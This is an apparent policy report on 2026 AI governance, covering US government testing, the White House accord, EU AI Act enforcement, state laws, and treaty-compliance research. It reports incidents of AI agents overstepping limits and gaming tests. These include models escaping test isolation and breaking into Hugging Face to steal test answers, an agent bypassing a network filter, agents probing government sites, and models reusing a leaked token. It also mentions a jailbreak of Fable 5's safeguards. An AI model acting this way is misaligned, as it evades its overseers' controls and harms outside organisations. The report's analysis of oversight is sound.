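Only OpenAI has publicly confirmed submitting a model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had given GPT-6 Astra to the government for review, and called the process "productive". Nothing public suggests that the review delayed or changed the model. OpenAI would probably have shared Astra anyway, because it had been giving American testers unreleased models since 2024.

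Google may have been the second. On 30 September it limited its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and gave the American government early access, according to Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. Google planned to use these first users' reports to guide any wider release. It could have given the government access under the framework or under Google DeepMind's May agreement.

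The clearest delay came in late June, before the framework existed, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 partners while federal agencies evaluated it. Quartz (2026) reported that CAISI carried out the evaluation and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. The agencies were interested in the model's coding, biology and hacking abilities, so the review was broader than the one in Trump's order. Transformer had described CAISI as marginal to the government's handling of GPT-5.6. The two accounts are compatible if CAISI ran the tests and other officials made the decisions.

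This case is unusually good evidence that a government changed what a lab did, because OpenAI made its own preference clear. OpenAI limited the release at the government's request, though no agreement obliged it to. Its launch announcement said that such a process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. OpenAI described the limited preview as the best route to a wider release.

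Critics concluded that the voluntary scheme was in practice a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the usually right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", citing GPT-5.6 and the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, which usually leans left, described the August framework as voluntary "in name only". In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* had similarly complained that the White House was running a "shadow AI policy", intervening in single companies without clear rules.

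The order rules out mandatory licensing. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that it also creates much of what a licensing system would need, above all a government test for when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. The critics are right that after June a lab could hardly treat a request from this administration as optional. But their two main examples came before the framework, so they are evidence about the administration's willingness to intervene, not about how the framework works. The framework might even have made interventions more predictable for companies that have read it.

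### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and its more capable counterpart, Mythos 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led the company to suspend both. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the department's private letter required Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national could use either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls after 18 days, and users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

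The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 Worldwide As US Lifts Export Controls*.

Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. In its tests, three less capable models (its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) found the same flaws and reproduced the same demonstration. The company also complained that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. If Anthropic's tests were sound, suspending Fable 5 did very little to stop attackers, who could have used one of the other models. The government may have had evidence for its position, but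 it has not published any.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. CAISI tested and endorsed it. The classifier also made the product somewhat worse for ordinary users, at least at first, because some routine coding and debugging requests went to the older Opus 4.8 instead, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reported.

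Anthropic also promised to give the government models and safeguards to test before release, to share information about jailbreaks and misuse, and to put resources into joint research. In 2024 it had already agreed to joint research and pre-release access, and in 2025 it had let government testers attack unreleased versions of its classifiers. The promise to share information about misuse may have gone further than these earlier steps. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

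Lutnick announced that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovConWire. A month earlier, Trump's order had disclaimed any power to require approval. The department got its leverage from export law rather than from Anthropic's agreement with CAISI. CAISI's tests apparently had little influence on the decision to suspend the models, but its endorsement of the new classifier helped Anthropic get Fable 5 back on sale.

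### What the September accord added

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the subtitle "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. It fits on one page. Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Each company promised four layers of control:

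1. internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and that stop the models from breaking into systems "in unintended ways";
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same controls;
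4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that they did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. The government does not appoint the auditors.

Four companies had signed both this accord and a testing agreement with CAISI: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft had signed only the testing agreement, and Meta and Nvidia had signed only the accord.

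The first two layers were largely familiar. All six companies had published safety frameworks by August 2025, and METR found that every framework assigned responsibility to someone inside the company. All except xAI had also promised the Biden White House in 2023 that they would red-team their models. The clause about models breaking into systems is more specific than anything in the 2023 promises, and it came two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had spent those two months tightening its controls against such break-ins.

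The outside auditor goes further than most of the outside work that labs had described before 2026, which tested what models could do. To audit a lab's controls, an outsider would also need to see whether an alarm went off, who received it and what they did about it. OpenAI moved closer to this kind of audit in July, when it hired the non-profits METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same.

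Two of the six signers had already promised something at least as demanding as the third layer 17 days before the accord. The accord may have extended the idea to the other four, but its wording is looser, because an auditor who visits once a year would satisfy it.

OpenAI also had the fourth layer. According to OpenAI (2026), its board's Safety and Security Committee was receiving regular briefings on the company's new controls by July. It is unclear whether any of the other companies had an independent board committee that did this.

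| Signer | Internal controls before the accord | Outside checks before the accord | Board committee | What was probably new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety framework since 2023; internal advisory group | Government testers, METR and others; embedded evaluators pledged | Yes | Very little |
| Anthropic | Safety framework since 2023 | Government testers, METR; embedded evaluators pledged | Unclear | Possibly the committee |
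| Google | Safety framework since 2024 | British testers; American agreement of May 2026 | Unclear | Audit of controls, possibly the committee |
| Meta | Safety framework since February 2025 | Some outside evaluations of models | Unclear | Audit of controls, possibly the committee |
| Nvidia | Framework since early 2025, without thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Outside red-teaming promised in 2023 | Unclear | Probably most of it |
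| xAI | Final framework since August 2025 | American agreement of May 2026; earlier promise of outside attacks on safeguards dropped | Unclear | Probably most of it |

The accord therefore required the least of companies that had already done the most. It could matter most at xAI, which has the worst record of keeping such promises. Nvidia mainly sells the chips on which others train their models, and it is unclear how many of its own models would count as "frontier models", the kind the accord covers.

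### The incidents that came first

The Hugging Face attack took place in July during an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability. The company had switched off the filters that normally block such work. The models were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they found a previously unknown flaw in software that fetched packages for them, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the attack on its own systems, and OpenAI's noticed the unusual activity on its side, but government testers did not discover it.

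OpenAI then locked away the unreleased prototype involved and accepted tighter controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". In August, it paused some training for two weeks. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

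OpenAI stopped more work in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked that pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

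| Change in 2026 | What came before it | Known part of government testers |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended, June | Amazon researchers' report; Commerce Department order | CAISI later tested the repair |
| GPT-5.6 Sol limited to about 20 partners, June | Request from the administration | CAISI evaluated the model meanwhile |
| OpenAI's training pause, August | Hugging Face attack; early signs from Astra | None known |
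| Anthropic's halted evaluations and training, August | Breaches during evaluations | Possibly some, through a British test |
| OpenAI's wider pause, September | Agents evading controls or probing government sites | None known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September | OpenAI's internal tests | None known |

Every change in the table came before the companies signed the accord, so the accord cannot have caused any of them unless the labs acted early because they were negotiating it. The incidents are a better explanation for the changes, and they probably help explain the accord too, since it deals directly with models that hack by accident.

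Government testing did contribute a little. In its July account of the attack, OpenAI cited results from Britain's AI Security Institute showing that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long, complex cyber operations. It wrote that the attack showed these "theoretical capabilities" applied in the real world. OpenAI had government evidence of what its models could do, but the changes it described came after the attack.

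The British institute also had an incident in late July, while it was testing models on simulated networks. The models had live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions the institute recorded, 17 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public, and separately put code for attacking a piece of software on the open internet, though the setup didn't work. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. The institute acknowledged that it had not told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet.

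After this incident and a similar one at Irregular, a private testing company, OpenAI promised to review how it works with outside testers, including when to allow internet access and when a test must stop. A government tester therefore contributed to a change in a lab's procedures, although partly through a fault in the tester's own setup. Anthropic may have been responding to the same incident when it halted outside cyber evaluations in August, since its model took most of the unsanctioned actions.

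The government's background influence is harder to judge. After the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market, every lab knew that a serious incident might get its own model withdrawn, and a company that pauses its own training makes an official order seem less necessary. But OpenAI and Anthropic would have had strong reasons to act after the summer's breaches even if the government had never intervened, so the wish to avoid government action may have added only a little.

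### Who checks the accord

By 8 November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance with the accord, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The testing centre would be the obvious monitor, but it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing most of its findings. No company seems to have published an audit under the accord by December.

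On 4 October, Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm says the force's task is to coordinate federal policy so that America stays ahead. The report could cover the companies' progress, but nobody has announced that it will.

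Trump called the arrangement "tremendous self-policing". The administration defends it by arguing that heavy regulation would slow American companies while China catches up, and that a company is responsible for the safety of its own technology. Zuckerberg argued that several layers of audits and reviews should give people more confidence in what each lab builds. The signers still accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

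The Hugging Face attack is a better argument for self-policing than any of these. One of the models involved was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a government tester who receives a model up to 30 days before its launch would never have seen it. Only controls that work every day inside the company could have stopped the attack, and the accord is the first of the American arrangements to focus on them.

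OpenAI had an internal advisory group and a board committee in July, and its models still escaped. Critics want outsiders who can check a company's controls without depending on its goodwill, but under the accord a company can limit what its evaluators see or stop using them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI systems on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that letting labs police their own models weakens independent checks on systems that can do real harm. Some members of Congress had already criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" in August, according to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026).

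Even an honest auditor would also face a technical problem, because there is no standard way to test how safely an AI agent behaves, according to Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies such evaluations. In his example, a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the correct flight will miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Each company under the accord chooses its own auditor and method, so two companies could pass very different audits.

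The board committees will be the easiest part to check. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Nvidia are publicly traded and describe their committees in public filings, so outsiders should be able to see within a year whether these three have set one up. Outsiders will depend on what the companies choose to publish about the audits. The six-month progress reports that Wang and colleagues proposed for such pledges would be due at the end of March 2027.

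## The EU Code of Practice and binding law

A lab that offers its models in the European Union has legal duties under the EU AI Act, passed in 2024, whether or not it signs anything. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 describes one way to meet them. By contrast, a lab can leave the American testing agreements or ignore the September accord without breaking a law. If legal force makes labs change, the change should be easiest to find in the EU.

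### What is voluntary and what is not

Article 53 of the act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable models, which the act classes as carrying "systemic risk", to evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

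The act states these duties briefly, so independent experts wrote the code to explain how to carry them out. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53. The chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55 and is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. A company can show that it complies with the act by signing and following the code. The Commission says a company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance "through other means".

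Signing therefore adds much less work than the length of the code suggests, since most of that work is required anyway. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signers could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. He added that the Trump administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

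The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In August 2026 the Commission wrote to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts their number at more than 30, although the commissioner responsible later spoke of about 20. Some may have had a good reason, because the act gives models released before August 2025 two more years to comply. Even so, the duties seem to have had a weak effect on these companies while the Commission could not enforce them.

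### Writing a rule from existing practice

Before the Commission published the final code, Stelling and other researchers compared the third draft's 16 safety and security commitments with what companies had already published. They searched the safety frameworks, model cards and similar documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For each measure under these commitments, they collected passages showing that a company already did something similar or had promised to. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

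The researchers did not claim that these companies complied with the draft. A passage could be relevant to a measure and still fall well short of it, and the comparison covered what companies wrote rather than what they did. But the comparison provides a record of companies' stated practices from before the code's duties took effect, which the White House commitments lacked.

Some parts of the code could not have had a precedent, because they involve reporting to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules for these models. The table compares the main duties in the final code with the practices described in earlier sections.

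| Duty in the code | Earlier practice | What the code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | Twelve companies had published one by March 2025, one of them as a draft | The AI Office receives it |
| Go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable | Seven of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting development | A commitment under a regulator's eye, though the company sets the criteria |
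| Report on each new model | Common among the largest labs, but xAI released Grok 4 without a model card | The AI Office receives a report around the time of release |
| Have outsiders evaluate the model | Regular at OpenAI and Anthropic, less so elsewhere | Outside evaluation becomes the default, with exceptions |
| Report serious incidents | Voluntary disclosure | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

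The first four duties mostly formalise what OpenAI and Anthropic already did, but following them would be a large change for a company such as xAI.

Basing a rule on existing practice makes it easier to defend. A company cannot easily call a measure impossible when five competitors have described doing it. The drafters needed such arguments. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) says the code missed its May deadline partly because of criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. A week before the code was published, 46 European chief executives had joined a campaign to "stop the clock" on the rules.

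The method also limits how much a rule can change what labs do. A measure that no lab has tried is easy to attack as unproven, so the practices of the most demanding lab tend to become the upper limit. That limit may be low. The SaferAI study of safety frameworks suggests that even the best provisions of all twelve frameworks combined would have earned only about half of the possible score.

The labs still prefer this way of making rules. In September 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that industry practices, evolving quickly under government oversight, could reduce the risks without a "race to the bottom" (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). They are right that a detailed rule about AI testing can be out of date within a year. But industry practice can get worse. Several labs have weakened their pledges to pause, and a rule that followed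 industry practice would have weakened too.

The code partly guards against this. Its signers promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic, which had already signed the code, dropped its own pledge to pause, but its promise under the code remained. Anthropic can still decide what counts as acceptable, but it has to justify its criteria to a regulator.

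### Who signed

About 26 companies had signed the Code by 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 that had signed in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere and the French lab Mistral. At least one small firm, Accexible, was on its list in April 2026 but not in September. Google signed despite worrying that the rules could slow the development and use of AI in Europe.

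xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It supported that part but thought that the rest would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Since the act still applies, xAI must find other ways to show that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the Chinese companies that have not signed.

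Comparing Meta, which refused to sign the code, with the companies that signed is a weak test of the effect of signing. The act binds them all, so any difference between them would show only what signing added to the law. Since refusing, Meta has also carried out more evaluations and updated its safety framework. Signing cannot explain those changes, but the act, Californian law or Meta's own plans might.

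Refusing to sign the code could matter more for outside evaluation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has said the act obliges companies to have external experts test very capable models, according to the Portuguese newspaper ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not require outsiders to do it. The code is more explicit, so a company that hasn't signed it might contest her reading. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on who is qualified to do this work.

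### The first requests for information

Before August 2026, the EU depended on the labs' goodwill, much as the UK government did. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes the EU as relying on negotiated access to American models. Agence Europe reported, for instance, that Anthropic offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

On 2 August the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported. Neither the American nor the British testing centre has any of these powers.

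The AI Office used the mildest of its powers, the request for information, within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first letters to 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, found the office "very cooperative" before August and noticeably more demanding afterwards. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in America, Europe and Asia received letters. Virkkunen said in an interview reported by TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, had to answer questions about safety.

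Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) lists the topics of the safety letters:

- how the lab protects its models from theft, whether by people or by other AI systems;
- what access it gives to outside evaluators;
- what it does about their safety recommendations;
- how it monitors a model's use after release.

The questions about evaluators address the weakest parts of the American and British agreements, which are how deeply testers can examine a model and what happens when they find a fault. A lab that has ignored its testers' advice must now either admit this to a regulator or risk a fine for a misleading answer. The Commission also sent the companies guidance on how to arrange outside evaluations, which could change what they do next, although it is not binding.

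All the companies answered, Virkkunen told ECO in November, and her officials were still analysing the replies.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The EU's AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic soon after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. Both labs had already given the office documents voluntarily, but it judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. This is a small but clear example of what legal force can do, because a government without such powers would have had to accept the documents or keep asking.

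On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and how the companies had corrected their practices, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts, helped write the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

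Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had filed incident reports, as the act requires. But she said that the reports did not give her office the full picture and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She thought companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. A legal duty to report doesn't help much with that problem, because a company can report only what it has noticed.

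It is also unclear whether the act covers these incidents. It generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, and one of the models involved was a prototype, so several lawyers think the act does not apply. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that although the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, they would apply once a model escaped and affected the European market.

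Although the lawyers' reading is closer to the exemption's wording, the official's better fits its purpose, because legislators presumably exempted testing in the belief that it would stay inside the laboratory. If a court sided with the lawyers, the most demanding AI law in force would not cover the most serious AI incidents of 2026, and the labs' own controls would matter even more.

The Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty by mid-October, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, and it does not appear to have announced either since. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff. The office is building secure facilities to test models itself, but has not announced a test of a leading American model under its new powers. In November, civil society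 organisations, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the hardest duties still rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, Uuk reported.

### What has changed at the labs

The best-documented change is that OpenAI and Anthropic now report serious incidents to a European regulator. They might have told the regulator something anyway, since both also disclosed their incidents publicly. But companies had no duty to report such incidents to the regulator before August 2025, and it can now ask for more information when a report lacks detail.

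The evidence from safety frameworks is less encouraging. xAI published its final framework in August 2025, the month the duties took effect and weeks after it agreed to sign the safety chapter. The final version was weaker than the draft. Six months later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The AI Office could not yet enforce the rules when either company made its change, so neither case shows how a lab behaves when it might be fined. But both suggest that a duty without enforcement is not much better than a pledge at stopping a company from lowering its standards.

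Mistral shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether the code has changed what a lab does. It signed the code, which requires a safety framework for models with systemic risk, but by June 2026 it had not published the framework it promised in Seoul. Mistral may have ignored the requirement, concluded that none of its models fall under it, or sent the AI Office a document that the public can't see. The code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where this is needed to deal with the risks. A binding rule can therefore change what a company does while leaving less public evidence than the Seoul pledge did.

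No lab seems to have publicly blamed the code for delaying a European release. Europeans lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 because of decisions in Washington, which probably also explain why Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to American organisations.

The Commission also cannot take credit for the training pauses of August and September. OpenAI announced its first pause before the AI Office sent its first letters, and the questions about the summer's incidents came even later. The prospect of European fines may have made the labs more cautious, but they had more immediate reasons to pause.

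The strongest legal intervention of the year came from the United States, where the Commerce Department's export controls in June made Anthropic suspend two models and strengthen its safeguards. The European Commission can also take a model off the market, though probably not as quickly. How labs respond to a duty may depend more on whether they expect it to be enforced than on whether it is binding.

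### California, New York and Illinois

American states have meanwhile passed laws of their own.

| Law | Main duties | Already common at the largest labs | Probably new |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models; report critical incidents | Frameworks and system cards | Reports to the state; penalties for breaking one's own framework |
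| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar duties | Frameworks and system cards | Reports of incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Outside tests of models | Regular audits required by law |

SB 53 lets each company decide what goes into its framework, so for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google it mostly makes a voluntary document compulsory. The state can now seek up to $1 million for a violation. A large developer that released a major model without a report, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025, would risk a penalty. So would a company that failed to follow its own framework, which may lead companies to promise less.

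SB 53 also goes beyond earlier practice by requiring large developers to regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries cover the period before release, which the European act largely exempts. But the law defines a critical incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face attack caused neither. California might still have learned of the attack under another part of the definition, which covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception revealed a greater risk of catastrophe.

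Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to New York's law before signing it, so it is close to California's SB 53. A lab that complies with SB 53 will therefore have little to add beyond reporting faster than California's deadline, which is usually 15 days.

The audits required by Illinois's SB 315 go furthest beyond what labs did before 2026, when outsiders mostly tested models rather than checking whether companies followed their own rules. The six companies that signed the White House accord have since promised outside audits of their controls. If they keep that promise, SB 315 will partly write an existing practice into law when its audits begin in 2028. It would still matter for a company that no longer wanted to follow the accord by then. Congress could prevent the audits from starting by passing the draft Great American AI Act, which contains a clause that would override state laws.

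## What research on treaties and industry programmes found about signing and changing

AI labs are too few, and their agreements too recent, for a reliable comparison of signers with non-signers. Political scientists and economists have made that comparison for treaties and voluntary pollution programmes, where dozens of countries or hundreds of companies signed, many others didn't, and both groups left years of comparable records.

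### Why states keep most of their treaties

By the mid-1990s many scholars of international law had concluded that states keep most of their treaties, and that enforcement does little to explain this. On this view, a state that breaks a treaty has usually misread a vague clause, lacked the capacity to comply, or faced an unforeseen change, so technical help and openness should improve compliance more than punishment would.

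Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance with treaties was high but not that enforcement was unimportant. States choose what they promise and rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so high compliance may only mean that the treaty required little change. The paper illustrates this with a school board member who wants to show that budget cuts haven't hurt her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at concerts there and in a district that made no cuts, and hears very few in either. But the orchestras that lost three-quarters of their rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

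Downs and his co-authors therefore judged a treaty by its depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They suggested estimating what states would have done from their policies when they signed, or from the trend in those policies before signing. An agreement that only formalises existing practice has zero depth, and its signers can comply perfectly without changing anything.

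They used a simple model to show why deeper treaties need more enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Both gain from the deal, but each would do better in the short run by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. As the promised cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In their example, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The payoffs are invented, and different ones would change these percentages but not the overall pattern.

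The promises that companies made in Seoul differed in how much sacrifice they required. Publishing a safety framework required little, but holding back a dangerous model could require a great deal. The text provided no more enforcement for the second promise than for the first.

### The dispute over Article VIII

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lets each member decide when to accept Article VIII of its founding treaty. A country that accepts it promises not to restrict payments for current transactions such as imports and interest. For example, if an importer owes a foreign supplier dollars, the authorities must let the importer get them. A country can't withdraw its acceptance, and the IMF rarely punishes one that breaks the promise.

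Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used a regression on data from 133 countries between 1967 and 1997 to estimate how likely a country was to have restrictions in a given year. She controlled for its growth, reserves, balance of payments, use of IMF loans and the time since it last had restrictions. One year after a country's last restrictions, the estimated probability was 87% if it hadn't accepted Article VIII and 69% if it had. The difference peaked at about 27 percentage points after two years and had almost vanished by the sixth year.

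Simmons thought that governments complied to protect their reputation with investors and traders, who would notice a broken promise. She acknowledged that countries had not signed at random, but she did not correct for this, partly because a reviewer thought her economic variables probably captured most of the difference.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data and disagreed. Starting about four years before countries signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. In those last years before signing, they already behaved like countries that had signed. The IMF encouraged this order of events, because it pressed governments to lift their restrictions first and urged them to sign afterwards.

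She compared the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. Researchers can adjust for age or weight, but not for a difference they haven't measured. Here the unmeasured difference might be a government's commitment to open markets, which would make the government more willing to sign and less likely to impose restrictions.

To deal with this, von Stein estimated three equations together. One predicted which countries would sign, and the other two predicted restrictions among signers and among non-signers. Some countries signed even though their measured circumstances made it unlikely. If those countries also had fewer restrictions than expected, an unmeasured factor probably influenced both. The model estimates how strongly the two are linked and subtracts that from the treaty's apparent effect.

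With this correction, signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing from the second year on. A standard model had put the second-year effect at 23 points. She concluded that selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the standard estimate, depending on the year. In her view, Article VIII mainly worked as a screen that let investors identify governments that had already made the difficult changes.

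Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government that doubts it can comply won't sign, and one that has signed will try harder to comply because it has staked its reputation. They added that a government may lift restrictions early because it plans to sign, so the early change is partly an effect of the treaty. (The same problem arises if a lab expands its testing while still negotiating an agreement.) Von Stein had considered this and found it unlikely, because restrictions crept back up about two years after countries signed, and a government that had behaved well only for its reputation would have been foolish to relapse so soon.

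Simmons and Hopkins also found a technical fault. One of von Stein's variables marked every year after a country had signed, so it perfectly predicted that the country was a signer in those years. The usual estimation method has no valid solution when a variable predicts the outcome perfectly, although some software will still print numbers.

Their most damaging test was to run von Stein's model without its correction for hidden selection. The estimate rose only from about 13 points to 16, when it should have moved much closer to Simmons's if selection explained the gap between the two studies. Most of the gap came from a routine choice about how to model the time since a country's last restrictions. When they made von Stein's choice in Simmons's model, its estimate fell to about 12 points.

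This suggests that von Stein overstated the role of selection, but also that Simmons's 27-point result depended heavily on a debatable technical choice.

For their own estimate, Simmons and Hopkins used matching, which pairs each signer with a very similar non-signer. They compared the pairs over six years, from four years before signing to the year after. For 42 to 47 of the 66 signers, they found a country that had restrictions just as often in the first four years and was similar in income, growth, trade and many other measures. These measures included signs of a government's commitment to open markets, such as membership of the world trade body. Signers were 17.7 points less likely than their matches to have restrictions in the year of signing and 24.2 points less likely in the year after. Both estimates have wide margins of error. The difference could plausibly be zero in the year of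 signing and anywhere from 4 to 43 points in the year after.

| Analysis | How much less likely signers were to have restrictions |
|---|---|
| Raw difference over all years, calculated from von Stein's counts | 50 points |
| Simmons, adjusting for economic conditions | 18 points after one year, 27 at the peak |
| von Stein, also correcting for hidden selection | 13 points at first, then about zero |
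| Simmons's model with von Stein's treatment of time | 12 points |
| Simmons and Hopkins, matched countries | 18 points in the year of signing, 24 in the next |

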